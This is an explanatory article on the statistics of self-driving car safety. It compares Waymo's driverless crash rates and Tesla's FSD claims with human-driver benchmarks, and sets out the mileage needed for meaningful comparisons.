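This chance falls to 5% when r × N is about 3. If a fleet has driven N miles without a death, its death rate is therefore no higher than about 3/N, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at most 1.1 per 100 million miles takes about 273 million miles without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published this calculation in 2016 and got 275 million miles, using a slightly lower death rate.

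The requirement rises to about 430 million miles if one person dies during the test, and to about 570 million if two do. Waymo's fleet has passed 275 million miles since June, but it has been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but a count that ignores fault includes the crash, as it would for a human driver. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

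Showing that a rate is below a limit takes far fewer miles than measuring the rate itself. For example, measuring a death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.7 billion miles at the death rate for human drivers.

Milder crashes are more common, so it takes less driving to estimate their rate. The table applies the 3/N rule to several kinds of crash. The first three rates are Waymo's estimates for human drivers on the streets where it operates.

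| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to show a rate no worse |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death, all US roads | 0.011 | 273 million |

In Austin, where both companies run taxis, Waymo puts the human rate at 3.25 injury crashes per million miles and its own at 0.52. Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in its first 380,000 miles there, which doesn't rule out reported minor injuries. Even if nobody had been hurt, Tesla's true injury crash rate could have been as high as 7.9 per million miles, more than twice the human rate. A million miles without an injury would lower that upper limit to 3.0, just under the human rate, and lowering it to Waymo's rate would take 5.8 million.

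Tesla customers drive 275 million miles with FSD in about ten days. Those miles test the software and a supervising driver together, so they can't replace driverless miles.

### Waymo's cars against human drivers

In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared the crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles with that of human drivers. For Waymo's rate, they counted the crashes it has to report to NHTSA. For the human rate, they divided crashes in state police records by the miles people drove in the same areas, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways.

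The researchers then raised the human injury rate, because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. They also weighted the human figures toward the districts where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

The crash rates for both groups count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. US police record about two crashes per million miles, but an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the rate is 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles. Comparing a taxi fleet with the lower figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

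Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than expected from the human crash rate. They had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. Their crash rate was not significantly higher than the human rate in any of the 11 crash types.

The gap has stayed about the same as Waymo has expanded. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier Waymo study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, and Waymo's data page gives 82% for 271.3 million miles. The table gives the counts behind the latest figures. The first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

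| Crashes to June 2026 | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Injury, between vehicles at a junction | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
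| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance alone can't explain a gap that large. Allowing for random variation, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

Even without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, because the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77. Waymo made no such correction to the airbag figures, which also show an 82% reduction.

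Another objection is that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so there is often nobody in the car to hurt. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off the Waymo's own airbags were 95% less frequent than for human drivers.

The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Over 25 million miles, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than for those from the 2018 to 2021 model years. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap. Nobody has a reliable count of the miles that sober, attentive people drive, so there is no crash rate for those drivers to compare with Waymo's.

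Quartz (2026) reported a reservation that is harder to answer, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures also exclude freeways, where Waymo has few miles, so they don't show how the cars would do on the highways where Tesla's customers drive most of their FSD miles. None of the cities covered gets much snow.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes that driverless-car companies reported from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of the crashes.

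Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Even if the researchers had wrongly left out as many Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still have been 37% lower than the human rate.

The reduction varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. IIHS found an overall reduction of 81% in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

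Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Better perception could therefore do little to prevent many of Waymo's remaining crashes.

Lidar should help most in the dark. 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, says that despite Waymo's lidar and radar, a larger share of its crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark. Waymo's crash rate in the dark could still be lower. Suppose that over the same miles people have 100 crashes, 30 of them in the dark, and Waymo has 32, 12 of them in the dark. Waymo's share is higher, at 38% against 30%, but it has 60% fewer crashes in the dark. Taxis also probably drive more at night than private cars do, which would raise Waymo's share. Comparing crash rates in the dark would require human mileage by hour of the day, but Waymo says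 the public mileage figures are annual averages.

### Tesla's "10x safer"

Tesla has published no comparable study of its taxis. Its safety claims come from customers' cars, where a person supervises FSD. Its finance chief said that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Musk later showed a chart, based on a revised method, with 85% fewer crashes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports that in November 2026 Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

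Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or similar restraint deploys. It divides the miles driven with FSD by the number of these collisions and compares the result with an average for all US drivers.

In May 2026, Reuters reported several faults in this comparison. Senators Markey and Blumenthal repeated them in their June letter, which also cites Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars.

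The most serious fault is that Tesla compared its airbag crashes with federal figures for tow-away crashes, many of which are less severe. Suppose, hypothetically, that human drivers have one tow-away crash every 500,000 miles, that an airbag deploys in half of them, and that cars using FSD have one airbag crash every 5 million miles. Tesla's method would make FSD look ten times as safe as human drivers, but comparing only airbag crashes would make it look five times as safe. The federal data has a separate airbag category that Tesla could have used.

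Tesla also compared its cars with the average US car, which is much older and less likely to have features such as automatic emergency braking. Its safety report partly corrects for this by including figures for manually driven Teslas. Comparing FSD with those cars removes the difference in age, but doesn't account for owners' tendency to use FSD in easier conditions.

Tesla's five-second window for attributing a crash to FSD is also much shorter than the 30 seconds in NHTSA's reporting rule. Tesla has defended its window as conservative because it includes crashes in which the driver had already switched the system off. A longer window includes more crashes that FSD led to, but also some that the driver caused after an ordinary takeover. The number of crashes attributable to FSD lies somewhere between the counts from the two windows, and finding it would require examining each crash.

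The last fault is that Tesla's data omit crashes that destroy the car's reporting equipment, reportedly including several fatal ones. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that damage and poor reception can cause it to miss events. These crashes are likely to be among the worst, so they matter most for a claim about major collisions.

Correcting these faults would shrink Tesla's advantage, but nobody outside the company can calculate by how much. FSD with an attentive driver may still be safer than a person alone, but Tesla has claimed far more than that in Europe. A Tesla manager told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*. That figure assumes that every vehicle in the United States becomes a Tesla using FSD. It equals about 80% of annual road deaths in the United States, while Sweden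 has a little over 200 road deaths a year.

Motorhead counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance from January to September 2026, of which 414 were off the highway. Both highway and non-highway crashes more than doubled in a year. Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than mileage because people now use FSD more in cities, but that shift can't explain much of the increase. Non-highway driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles and accounted for 44% of the crashes, so it had only slightly more crashes per mile than highway driving. This comparison is rough because the crash count may also include the older Autopilot, which people use mainly on highways.

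Federal records can't resolve the dispute, because NHTSA doesn't require companies to report their mileage. The agency describes its crash reports as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction, and ranks studies that relate crashes to mileage as stronger evidence than crash reports alone. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, the one company that volunteers its driverless mileage.

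### What differs besides the sensors

Suppose Tesla published full mileage and crash data for its taxis, and the data showed one injury crash per million miles in Austin, about twice Waymo's rate. Waymo's lidar and radar might explain the difference, but the two services differ in many other ways, and Tesla's supervised cars differ from both.

| | Waymo's taxis | Tesla's unsupervised taxis | Customers' Teslas with FSD |
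|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar, radar | Cameras | Cameras |
| Person responsible for watching the road | No | No | Yes |
| Where they drive | Service areas in 13 metropolitan areas | Service areas in a few cities | Wherever the owner goes, mostly highways |
| Remote staff | Yes, the car can ask them for information | Yes, they can move a stuck car | No |

Waymo also uses detailed maps, which it describes as especially helpful in poor visibility. With a map, the car can locate the kerb even when no sensor detects it. The company has a separate program that checks every path the driving network proposes and can block one that risks a collision. A Tesla could have better cameras and still crash more because it lacks such a check, or it could make up for weaker sensors by driving more slowly.

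Remote operators also make crash rates a less reliable measure of a car's perception, because they can prevent or cause crashes themselves. Motorhead reports that Tesla's remote operators intervened five times, and cites this as a reason to doubt that the taxis are fully autonomous.

Waymo's record shows that a car with lidar can be much safer than the average driver, but not how much of the improvement comes from lidar. The greatest reduction is in crashes at junctions, where human drivers run red lights and misjudge gaps. A car that never looks away and always obeys signals could avoid many of those crashes with cameras alone.

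Comparing Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation cars would be more useful, since the sixth has fewer cameras and lidars, but Waymo's data page pools all versions of the hardware and software. Waymo says it does this because splitting the miles would make the results less certain. Even separate figures would mix the effect of the sensors with the effects of a new vehicle and newer software.

### A trial that would isolate the sensors

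To isolate the effect of the sensors, a developer would have to build two versions of a car that are otherwise identical. One would use cameras, lidar and radar, and the other only cameras. The developer would train each version from scratch on its own sensors, with the same recorded drives and computing power, so that neither was a weakened copy of the other. Both would have the same maps, path checks and speed limits.

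Each morning, a random draw would assign cars to streets. Remote staff would follow the same rules for both versions, and the people judging the crashes wouldn't know which version was involved.

The mileage depends on the size of the difference. If the two versions have crash rates of λ₁ and λ₂ per mile, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level takes about this many miles for each:

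N ≈ 7.84 × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₂ − λ₁)²

Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If the camera-only version had twice as many, each version would need to drive about 35 million miles to detect the difference, and a fleet of Waymo's size could finish the trial in around four months. If the camera-only version had 20% more, each would need about 640 million miles, and the trial would take more than six years, during which the developer would have replaced the software many times.

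A developer that expects the camera-only version to crash more also can't responsibly send it out with passengers and nobody at the wheel. It could run the camera-only network on cars that drive with all their sensors, without letting the network control them, and count the people it missed. Every scene would then test both versions, which would take far fewer miles than waiting for crashes. Waymo has made a similar comparison by removing sensors while training its models, but hasn't published the figures. The test would also need a record of who was really on the street, and much of that record would come from the cars' lidar, which is one of the sensors being tested. People would have to check the scenes where the two versions disagree against the images and radar, or against a separate reference car.
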